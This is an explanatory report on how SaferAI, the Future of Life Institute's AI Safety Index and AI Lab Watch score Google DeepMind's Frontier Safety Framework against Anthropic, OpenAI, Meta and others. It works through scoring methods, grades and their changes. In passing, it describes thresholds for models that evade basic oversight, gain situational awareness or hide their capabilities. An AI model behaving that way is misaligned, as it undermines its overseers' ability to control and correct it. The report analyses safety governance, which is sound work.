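# Outside ratings of Google DeepMind's safety framework compared with its peers

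## The framework being rated and who rates it

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for finding severe risks in its most capable models and responding to them. These risks include help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024 and has revised it three times since. Outside groups score the framework, the company's behaviour, or both, and compare Google DeepMind with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and several smaller developers.

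### Why companies publish these policies

Most existing frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which a group of AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories voluntarily pledged to write frameworks for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve signatories that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments.

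Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the first version of Google DeepMind's framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May, a few days before the Seoul summit. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts the company as the third frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs in 2023. The summit turned what these three laboratories were already doing into an expectation for the whole industry. Google had also made safety promises to the US government at a July 2023 meeting that the Biden administration convened. Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that Google broke both those promises and the ones it made in Seoul when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the safety report that normally comes with a new model.

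Lawmakers have since built on the voluntary pledges. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. These rules make a framework's wording matter more than it did in 2024, but they also give companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

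The frameworks share a central component, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls capability thresholds. These are points at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.) Companies also describe their tests, their safeguards, and who makes the decisions, and some commit to pausing if the safeguards are not ready.

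Google DeepMind's main competitors have their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3 in February 2026, matches safeguards to how capable a model is. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group checks test results against a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them and the abilities a model would need.

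### How Google DeepMind's framework works

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1 (2026). It is organized mainly around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then asks what minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so.

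There are five CCLs. Three concern misuse, meaning harm that people do with the model's help:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) uplift:** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.
- **Cyber uplift:** the model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same.
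- **Harmful manipulation:** the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, again with severe harm as the likely result. Google labels this level exploratory.

The remaining two concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D), where the worry is that AI could help develop more powerful AI faster than society can manage. A model reaches the "acceleration" level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

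Version 3.1 also introduced the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set two TCLs, one for CBRN help and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it can learn enough about its deployment, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

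Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs what it calls a critical capability assessment, based on "early warning evaluations" that measure how close the model is to each threshold. To avoid underestimating the model, testers try to give it the tools and computing time that real users might. A later version gets a full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Small releases to trusted testers can also go ahead without a full assessment if the responsible reviewers accept the risk.

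For the ML R&D levels, Google DeepMind also allows itself to use how much its own research has sped up as evidence. Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does itself, whereas an outsider might work harder than its testers at eliciting dangerous biological capabilities from a model.

Each CCL has an alert threshold set slightly before it. A model that crosses the threshold may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold but did not reach the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's disclosures. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

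The safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring, user verification and account bans, limit what people can do with a running model or what it can do by itself. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can strip out the safety training and use the model freely.

Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on a scale from RAND, a US research institute, on which a higher security level (SL) means protection against a more capable attacker. Google adopts the goals of each RAND level but not the specific measures RAND lists for it. It recommends SL3 for the ML R&D acceleration level and SL4 for automation. For all three misuse CCLs it recommends SL2+, its own grade, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Google presents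 these grades as minimums for the whole industry and argues that they will achieve little unless every frontier developer adopts them. It can also accept a lower level for one of its own models, for instance if comparable models elsewhere are protected at that level.

In the final step, the review, Google estimates the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, which it calls residual risk. If the model has reached a CCL, staff must add a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual forms of this argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A model that has reached only a TCL needs the residual risk estimate but no safety case.

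The "appropriate governance function" (the framework's term) then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Reviewers may weigh how well the safeguards held up in testing, how wide the release will be, and whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. For misuse risks, this decision must come before an outside release. For ML R&D and misalignment risks, it must also come before high-risk uses inside Google, such as having a model automate AI research.

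Google has applied the scheme to its newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes separate CCL and TCL assessments for both CBRN and loss of control. On ML R&D, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans stay involved.

The framework has gone through four versions:

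- **1.0 (17 May 2024)** set CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies.
- **2.0 (4 February 2025)** added measures against models that might deceive people into giving up control, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported.
- **3.0 (22 September 2025)** brought in the harmful manipulation CCL and, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained, extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments at the advanced ML R&D levels.
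- **3.1 (17 April 2026)** added TCLs and SL2+, and was still the newest version on the framework page of Google DeepMind in late July 2026.

### Who does the rating

Outside ratings are broadly of two types. Framework ratings assess what a company's published policy promises, while conduct ratings assess what outsiders can see the company do, such as which tests it ran, what it disclosed and how it treats whistleblowers. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, because it may fail to follow a careful policy or may leave good internal practices out of the published one.

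SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, produces the main framework rating. The study by Stelling and colleagues is the fullest account of that rating. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on research papers and system cards (reports on individual models). The group later dropped these sources, reasoning that a framework is a standing commitment while a paper may record a single experiment, and that large companies publish more.

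The broadest rating of companies' conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. FLI's staff gather the evidence, and an outside panel grades companies in six areas. One of these areas is the published framework, so the index is partly a framework rating too. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, also covers safety practice well beyond the frameworks.

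| Rater | Who they are | Evidence they read | Document or conduct | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Nonprofit for AI governance and risk management | Published frameworks only | Document | July 2026 |
| FLI's AI Safety Index | Nonprofit focused on large-scale risk; seven outside experts give the grades | Company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Mostly conduct, with one area for the document | July 2026 |
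| AI Lab Watch | Project by Zach Stein-Perlman | Frameworks, model reports, safety research and other signs of practice | Mostly conduct | 15 September 2025 |

The dates of the ratings matter because Google kept revising its framework. AI Lab Watch last updated its site a week before version 3.0 appeared. Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment before February 2026, too early to cover version 3.1, although SaferAI has since updated its ratings website. Only that website and the FLI panel's ratings could reflect version 3.1.

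The three ratings are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, and builds on AI Lab Watch's tracking for technical safety research. The FLI panel does its own scoring, but if SaferAI overlooked a passage in Google's framework or left an important practice off its list, FLI's reviewers could easily miss it too. Agreement between the two on the framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

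SaferAI has a direct interest in one of the companies it scores, because it helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. It matters for G42's place in the ranking, but much less for Google DeepMind's scores. SaferAI's criteria follow a model of AI risk management that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and colleagues published in 2025, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A high score therefore means that a framework resembles what SaferAI thinks a framework should be. The study gives a quotation and a reason for every score, so readers can check the judgments.

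The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an advocate as well as a rater. In its own summary, it says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". When the July 2026 edition came out, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable.

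The review panel partly separates the grades from the campaigning of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI chose the seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but they are not neutral on policy. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. A panel that takes catastrophic risk very seriously will probably grade every company harshly, which affects how to interpret the absolute grades, but it has less obvious reason to favour one large developer over another.

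AI Lab Watch does not have an institution's campaign behind it. Its weakness is that it depends largely on one person's judgment and time.

METR, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, have each described what the frameworks have in common without scoring them. Two papers from 2024 proposed grading criteria but did not grade any company. Alaga and colleagues proposed seven criteria, marked from A to F, and Titus proposed nine. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, which only partly overlaps with how well they manage severe risks.

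## How SaferAI scores the framework

SaferAI gave version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework a score of 20%, the fifth highest among twelve companies. The top company scored only 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues published the score in December 2025, together with the marks behind it.

### From policy text to percentage

SaferAI breaks its ideal of risk management, drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, into 65 criteria, each describing a practice that a company should commit to. With twelve frameworks, that makes 780 separate marks. The criteria fall into four groups, which the study calls dimensions:

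- **Risk identification:** how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and models the steps by which a risk could turn into harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept (its risk tolerance) and how it would know that it had reached the limit. SaferAI looks for two kinds of measurable sign. A Key Risk Indicator (KRI), such as a capability threshold, shows how large a risk is. A Key Control Indicator (KCI) shows whether a safeguard works well enough.
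- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards themselves, including security against theft, protection against misuse and measures against loss of control, and how the company checks that they keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process, and what the company tells outsiders.

SaferAI expects companies to pair each KRI threshold with a KCI threshold in advance. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold. If they cannot, the company should pause development or deployment until they do.

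Each criterion comes with a checklist. One of them asks whether the company has clearly set out the most risk it would accept in every risk area. A company could express this as economic damage for cyberattacks or as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or it could simply describe a scenario. The researchers compare the framework's text with the checklist and choose one of seven marks:

| Mark | Meaning |
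|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the practice |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the practice |
| 25% | It addresses the practice partially, with few details |
| 50% | It has a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It is comprehensive and covers unusual cases |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks the difference between no mention and a brief mention needs more precision than differences in the middle.

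SaferAI also scores "we may consider" lower than "we will", because outsiders can't use a "may" to predict what the company will do or to show later that it broke its word. Google DeepMind loses marks here because its framework relies heavily on such phrasing. On some criteria, SaferAI gives credit for third-party audits even when a company's public promises are loose, because an auditor can verify what the company does. A company can also get full marks for robust evaluations by outsiders without equally robust ones of its own.

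SaferAI then combines the marks, weighting the four dimensions equally and the criteria within each dimension by how important it considers them. A July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows how this works for risk identification. Classifying known risks made up 40% of that dimension and searching for unknown risks 20%, which leaves 40% for risk modelling. Google DeepMind, then on version 2.0 of its framework, scored 25% for covering the risks described in the research literature and 10% for explaining which ones it left out. These two criteria had equal weight, so its mark for classification was 17.5%. It scored zero for searching for unknown risks. Its total for the dimension was 17%, which implies about 25% for risk modelling.

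One researcher gave the first marks for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked every mark for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. The study's own authors did all of this checking. The main protection against a shared blind spot is their published reasoning, which runs to more than 100,000 words and includes suggestions for how each company could improve each mark.

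### Google DeepMind's scores

Google DeepMind came behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%) and Meta (21%). Its result was uneven across the four dimensions:

| Dimension | Google DeepMind | Place among the 12 | Median | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | Joint 4th | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | Joint 3rd | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
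| Risk treatment | 27% | 4th | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | 12% | 10th | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Overall | 20% | 5th | 18% | Anthropic, 34% |

The four dimensions count equally, so the overall score is their average, (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5. The published figure is 20% rather than 21%, presumably because the dimension scores are rounded and the average of the unrounded scores is just below 20.5.

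Governance hurts Google DeepMind's rating the most. The company scores above the median on the other three dimensions, but on governance it beats only Magic and Cohere, two much smaller developers. A median governance score would have raised its overall score to 22.5%, putting it ahead of Meta.

SaferAI gives governance a quarter of the total score, but no reweighting of the dimensions would put Google DeepMind ahead of the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI scores higher on every dimension, and Anthropic scores higher on three and the same on risk analysis. G42's lead depends more on the weighting, because G42 scores higher on governance, at 38%, but lower on everything else. Even so, governance would have to count for less than about an eighth of the total before Google DeepMind moved ahead. Meta and Google DeepMind have the same combined score on identification, analysis and treatment,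 so Meta leads by one point overall because it scores three points higher on governance.

### The peer ceiling

No company scored above 50% on any dimension. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. They still chose a demanding standard because they think AI developers cannot rely on learning that way. Some harms from AI could be irreversible, abilities can improve unpredictably, and models might hide what they can do.

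The researchers calculated the peer ceiling by taking the highest mark any of the twelve companies had earned on each criterion and combining those marks using the normal weights. The result was 54%, three times the median. A company could reach it by copying commitments from other companies' frameworks, which addresses the reasonable objection that nobody could do well on such a test today.

The ceiling varies a lot by dimension:

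| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Google DeepMind's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 47% | 25 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 18 points |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 27 points |
| Risk governance | 75% | 63 points |

Governance accounts for nearly half of Google DeepMind's total distance from the ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can improve governance by adopting practices that already work elsewhere, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board risk committees. Measuring and limiting the risks of frontier AI, however, may require methods that nobody has developed yet, which would explain why even the best marks on risk analysis add up to only 39%. If they are right, governance is both Google DeepMind's lowest score and the one it could raise most easily, at least on paper.

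The qualification "on paper" matters. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer is a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may be able to learn from these companies. But companies with weaker models may also find it easier to write ambitious promises, because they are less likely to have to keep them soon, and practices that suit one company may not suit another.

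Some of the best governance marks belong to G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, a complication the study does not explore. For example, G42 got 90% for having a management risk committee, while the next-highest mark was 25%. So part of the governance ceiling reflects SaferAI's own advice, as adopted by one company. This is weaker evidence that the industry had independently found the practice workable, though it doesn't make the practice a bad one. Most of the ceiling does not depend on G42, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Naver all hold top marks on parts of governance.

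### How the score has changed since 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported the results in TIME. SaferAI scored six companies from 0 to 5, based on their strategies for modelling and reducing threats and on their red teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws). Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". Google DeepMind and OpenAI were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about managing risk. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments made their own assessments. SaferAI's main funders at the time were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

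Chow's article gives no figure for Google DeepMind, but later coverage allows a rough estimate. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) put Google DeepMind's 2024 score at twice Meta's, which TIME gave as 14%. That implies a score of about 28%, or 1.4 out of 5.

SaferAI published its second round of ratings on 17 July 2025. Google DeepMind scored 20% and fell behind both OpenAI and Meta. The same day, Hardin (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* that the company had also fallen behind OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's separate index.

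| Company | October 2024, all public documents | July 2025, frameworks only | December 2025, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% (2.2 out of 5) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak", about 28% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The drop from about 28% to 20% is not good evidence of a decline in safety. By the second round, SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and reports on individual models. It had also made its method more detailed, which the authors told TIME explained some of the differences in scores. Semafor left out these changes when it described the second round as the same analysis run again on newer frameworks. Google had also replaced version 1.0 of its framework with version 2.0. The two totals don't show how much each change contributed. To find out, SaferAI would have to score version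 1.0 against the current 65 criteria.

The score changes across companies fit SaferAI's decision to stop counting published safety research. Google DeepMind, which has published a lot of it, was one of only two companies whose scores fell. Meta and xAI, which had published less, gained the most. Campos gave TIME a similar explanation for Google's low score, saying that the company does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies.

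But scope can't easily explain everything. OpenAI also lost credit for its research and model reports, yet its score did not fall, most likely because its framework contained more firm commitments than Google's. The change in their relative positions is therefore somewhat better evidence than the fall in Google's score.

Google DeepMind replied that the reports did not take all of its safety work into account. That is true of SaferAI's method, as SaferAI itself says, but it is a weaker defence against Campos's main complaint about how little Google had committed to do. Campos also called the release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure", but that complaint is about conduct, and a score based only on frameworks should not include it.

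The July and December 2025 scores are easier to compare because SaferAI used the same criteria for both. Google DeepMind scored 20% each time, for version 2.0 of its framework in July and version 3.0 in December. Its risk identification score rose from 17% to 22%, so its scores on the other dimensions must have fallen slightly to leave the total unchanged.

These two rounds also give a rough idea of how much scores can change without a framework update. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point, although Stelling and colleagues describe only xAI and Google DeepMind as updating their frameworks during the analysis. The scores probably changed because SaferAI rechecked its marks. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* (2025) reported a range of 8% to 35% for what appears to be the same study, whose current text gives a top score of 34%. A one-point difference, such as the one between Google DeepMind and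 Meta, therefore means very little.

The Future of Life Institute mentions SaferAI's July 2026 update but gives no scores from it. The 20% score is for version 3.0 and may not apply to version 3.1. For example, SaferAI had marked Google down for having only one threshold level for most risks, and version 3.1 added the lower Tracked Capability Levels.

### Limits of the method

SaferAI scores promises as written, so a company loses no marks for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. They also acknowledge that public ratings might encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

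SaferAI defends its criteria by saying they cover things a company ought to state publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but SaferAI sees this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. This is a fair argument for scoring the documents, because outsiders can see when Google changes a published promise but may not know when it drops an internal practice.

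A more basic weakness is that SaferAI scores whether a framework includes a process and describes it in detail, but not whether the process is good. A company could define its capability thresholds precisely but set them so high that a dangerous model would fall below them. Another could promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Both would score well on the relevant criteria. To detect such problems, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform.

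The percentages can also suggest more precision than the method provides. The seven marks are verbal judgments with numbers attached, so their average does not measure risk. Anthropic's 34% does not mean its framework removes 1.7 times as much danger as Google's. The study treats the link between a better framework and lower risk as an assumption.

Finally, reasonable people can disagree about the marks. The line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is blurry, especially when a company's language is ambiguous. An average criterion makes up about 1.5% of the total, so moving it from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points. Some criteria count for much more. With the weights in the July 2025 table, the criterion on covering known risks makes up 5% of the total, so the same change adds 1.25 points, enough to reverse the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. To close the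 gap with OpenAI, Google DeepMind's marks would have to rise by one such step on about half of all 65 criteria.

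## How the FLI AI Safety Index grades the company

Google DeepMind received a C in the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, scoring 2.01 out of 4.3. It came third of nine companies, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28) and well ahead of Meta (1.32). The published framework determines a sixth of that score. The rest comes from reviewers' judgments of the company's testing, products, safety research, governance and openness.

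### From evidence to grade

FLI collects facts about every company on 37 topics, which it calls indicators. They fall into six domains:

- **Risk assessment (6 indicators):** tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders, and rewards for people who report flaws.
- **Current harms (9):** results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks (4):** the published policy, under the same four headings that SaferAI uses.
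- **Existential safety (4):** plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models used inside the company, safety research, and support for outside researchers.
- **Governance and accountability (4):** the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing (10):** openness about how models should behave, participation in voluntary agreements, incident reporting, and positions on AI regulation.

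For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI's staff gathered public evidence and, on 20 April, emailed each company a 35-question survey. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing, and others covered outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai answered.

The staff then put the evidence for each domain into a grading sheet, which they gave to the seven reviewers on 3 June. The reviewers are volunteers, and each grades only the domains that match their expertise. They give every company a grade from A+ to F and can add a short justification.

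The grading sheets define each letter grade in absolute terms, so in principle every company could get an A. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, an A for risk assessment required a detailed understanding of all the risks, including how likely they were, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant the company had not seriously engaged in risk assessment.

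Unlike SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can base a framework grade mainly on the capability thresholds and another on who has the power to stop a release. A reviewer for the Summer 2025 edition told FLI that they gave extra weight to risk treatment and governance because understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it.

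FLI turns the letters into numbers using the US grade-point system:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The domains count equally, although they have different numbers of indicators. If reviewers weighed the indicators within a domain evenly, each framework indicator would make up about 4% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator less than 2%. Dropping from a D- to an F lowers a grade by 0.7 points, while every other step lowers it by 0.3 or 0.4.

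### Google DeepMind's four results

FLI has published four editions of the index:

| Edition | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ (1.55) | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | D- (0.75) | 2nd of 6 |
| Summer 2025 | C- (1.76) | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) | 3rd of 7 |
| Winter 2025 | C (2.08) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | D (1.10) | D (1.17) | 3rd of 8 |
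| Summer 2026 | C (2.01) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | 3rd of 9 |

Google DeepMind lost second place to OpenAI in Summer 2025, even though its score rose by 0.21, because OpenAI's rose by 0.78. The gap has since stayed between 0.23 and 0.34.

Google DeepMind's result declined slightly in Summer 2026, for the first time. Its overall score was 0.27 below OpenAI's. Closing that gap would take about 1.6 more points in total across the six domains, or roughly five improvements of one grade step each. Matching Anthropic's B-, the highest framework grade in the edition, would not be enough on its own, because it would raise Google DeepMind's overall score by less than 0.17.

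### Grades by domain

FLI published both a numerical score and a letter grade for each domain in the first three editions, but only letter grades for the domains in Summer 2026.

| Domain | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C (2.10) | C- (1.8) | C+ (2.68) | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ (2.50) | C+ (2.5) | C (2.10) | C |
| Safety frameworks | D- (0.80) | D+ (1.5) | C+ (2.45) | C |
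| Existential safety | D (1.10) | D- (0.77) | D (1.15) | D |
| Governance and accountability | D+ (1.68) | D (1.0) | C- (1.80) | C- |
| Information sharing | D (1.13) | B (3.0) | C (2.28) | B- |

Two of Google DeepMind's grades changed between the last two editions of the index. Safety frameworks fell from C+ to C, and information sharing rose from C to B-.

In the Summer 2026 index, Google DeepMind received the same letter grade as OpenAI for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and scored one step lower in the other three domains. It matched Anthropic only on risk assessment. As in SaferAI's rating, its biggest gap with Anthropic was in governance, where Anthropic's B was four steps higher. However, SaferAI rates the risk governance described in the framework, while FLI's governance domain covers legal structure and whistleblowing.

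Google DeepMind has never placed higher than third on safety frameworks. In December 2024 it trailed OpenAI in this domain despite ranking above it overall, and in Summer 2025 it tied with Meta and xAI. The leaders were nearly level in Winter 2025, when Anthropic scored 2.65, OpenAI 2.55 and Google DeepMind 2.45. By Summer 2026 Anthropic had a B-, at least 0.4 points above Google DeepMind's C. Google had published version 3.1 of its framework in the meantime, but the panel's objections included Google's retreat from earlier pause commitments.

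The earlier rise in the framework score, from 1.5 to 2.45, followed the release of version 3.0 in September 2025. The new version probably explains only part of the rise, because Anthropic and OpenAI each gained about half a point in the same period, and DeepSeek, which had no framework in either edition, went from 0 to 0.55. These gains suggest that reviewers had become more generous, although DeepSeek may also have benefited from a new summary of Chinese regulation in the grading sheets. Google DeepMind still gained about 0.4 points more than Anthropic and OpenAI did. SaferAI, by contrast, gave versions 2.0 and 3.0 the same score of 20%.

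Google DeepMind's drop from B to C in information sharing in Winter 2025, and its rise from D to C- in governance, may largely be the result of FLI moving its lobbying indicator between the two domains. The indicator was in the transparency domain (now called information sharing) in December 2024, in governance in Summer 2025, and in information sharing again from Winter 2025. Reviewers marked Google DeepMind down for its lobbying, and each time the indicator moved, the company's score fell in the domain it joined and rose in the one it left. The combined score for the two domains barely changed, from 4.00 points in Summer 2025 to 4.08 in Winter 2025.

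This also means that almost all of Google DeepMind's overall gain in Winter 2025 came from other domains. Frameworks raised the overall score by 0.16, risk assessment by 0.15, and existential safety by 0.06, while current harms lowered it by 0.07.

### Why the letters give 1.95 and the published score is 2.01

Anyone who works out the Summer 2026 score from the published letters will get a slightly lower result than FLI did:

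(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.7 + 2.7) / 6 = 1.95

The difference arises because FLI averages the domain scores themselves and uses the letters only as labels, rounding down to choose each one. In Winter 2025, for example, it labelled Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment a C+ (2.3), though the score was 0.02 short of a B-. A domain score can therefore be up to 0.3 or 0.4 points above its letter's value. Google DeepMind's six letters in Summer 2026 are consistent with any overall score from 1.95 to just under 2.27.

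Rounding scores to letter grades can reverse the direction of a trend. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the average of Google DeepMind's letter grades rose from 1.88 to 1.95, although its actual scores fell from 2.08 to 2.01.

Google DeepMind's scores must therefore have fallen in domains where its letter grade stayed the same. Its information sharing score rose by at least 0.42, from 2.28 to 2.7 or more. For the overall score to fall anyway, the other five domain scores must have fallen by at least 0.79 in total. The frameworks score can have fallen by at most 0.45, since a C means a score of at least 2.0. That leaves a loss of at least 0.34 across risk assessment, current harms, existential safety and governance. Risk assessment is the most likely place for much of it, because a score of 2.68 could fall by almost 0.4 and still be a C+. Outsiders can't confirm this without the domain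 scores.

The Summer 2026 report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its tables but as a C+ in the text of its results section. A C+ starts at 2.3, so under the rounding rule the C is correct, and Axios also reported a C. The C+ is probably left over from the Winter 2025 report, in which OpenAI scored 2.31. The Summer 2026 report also introduces its nine companies as "eight", which appears to be another leftover from the previous edition. With a C, OpenAI has the same grade as Google DeepMind, but it is 0.02 points from the top of the C range, while Google DeepMind is 0.01 points from the bottom.

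### Comparing one edition with another

FLI changed the index each time it published a new edition:

| Edition | Indicators | Reviewers | Google DeepMind's response to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | Pointed FLI to public sources |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 6 | None |
| Winter 2025 | 35 | 8 | Answered |
| Summer 2026 | 37 | 7 | Answered |

The first two editions are the hardest to compare. In December 2024 the framework domain had eight indicators, including separate ones for pause conditions and for whether the company follows its own policy. FLI replaced them with SaferAI's four headings in Summer 2025. In the first edition, FLI also lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage with its survey. If FLI counted Google DeepMind among them, this lowered the company's overall score by about 0.05 points. Since then, FLI has treated survey participation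 as an ordinary indicator under information sharing.

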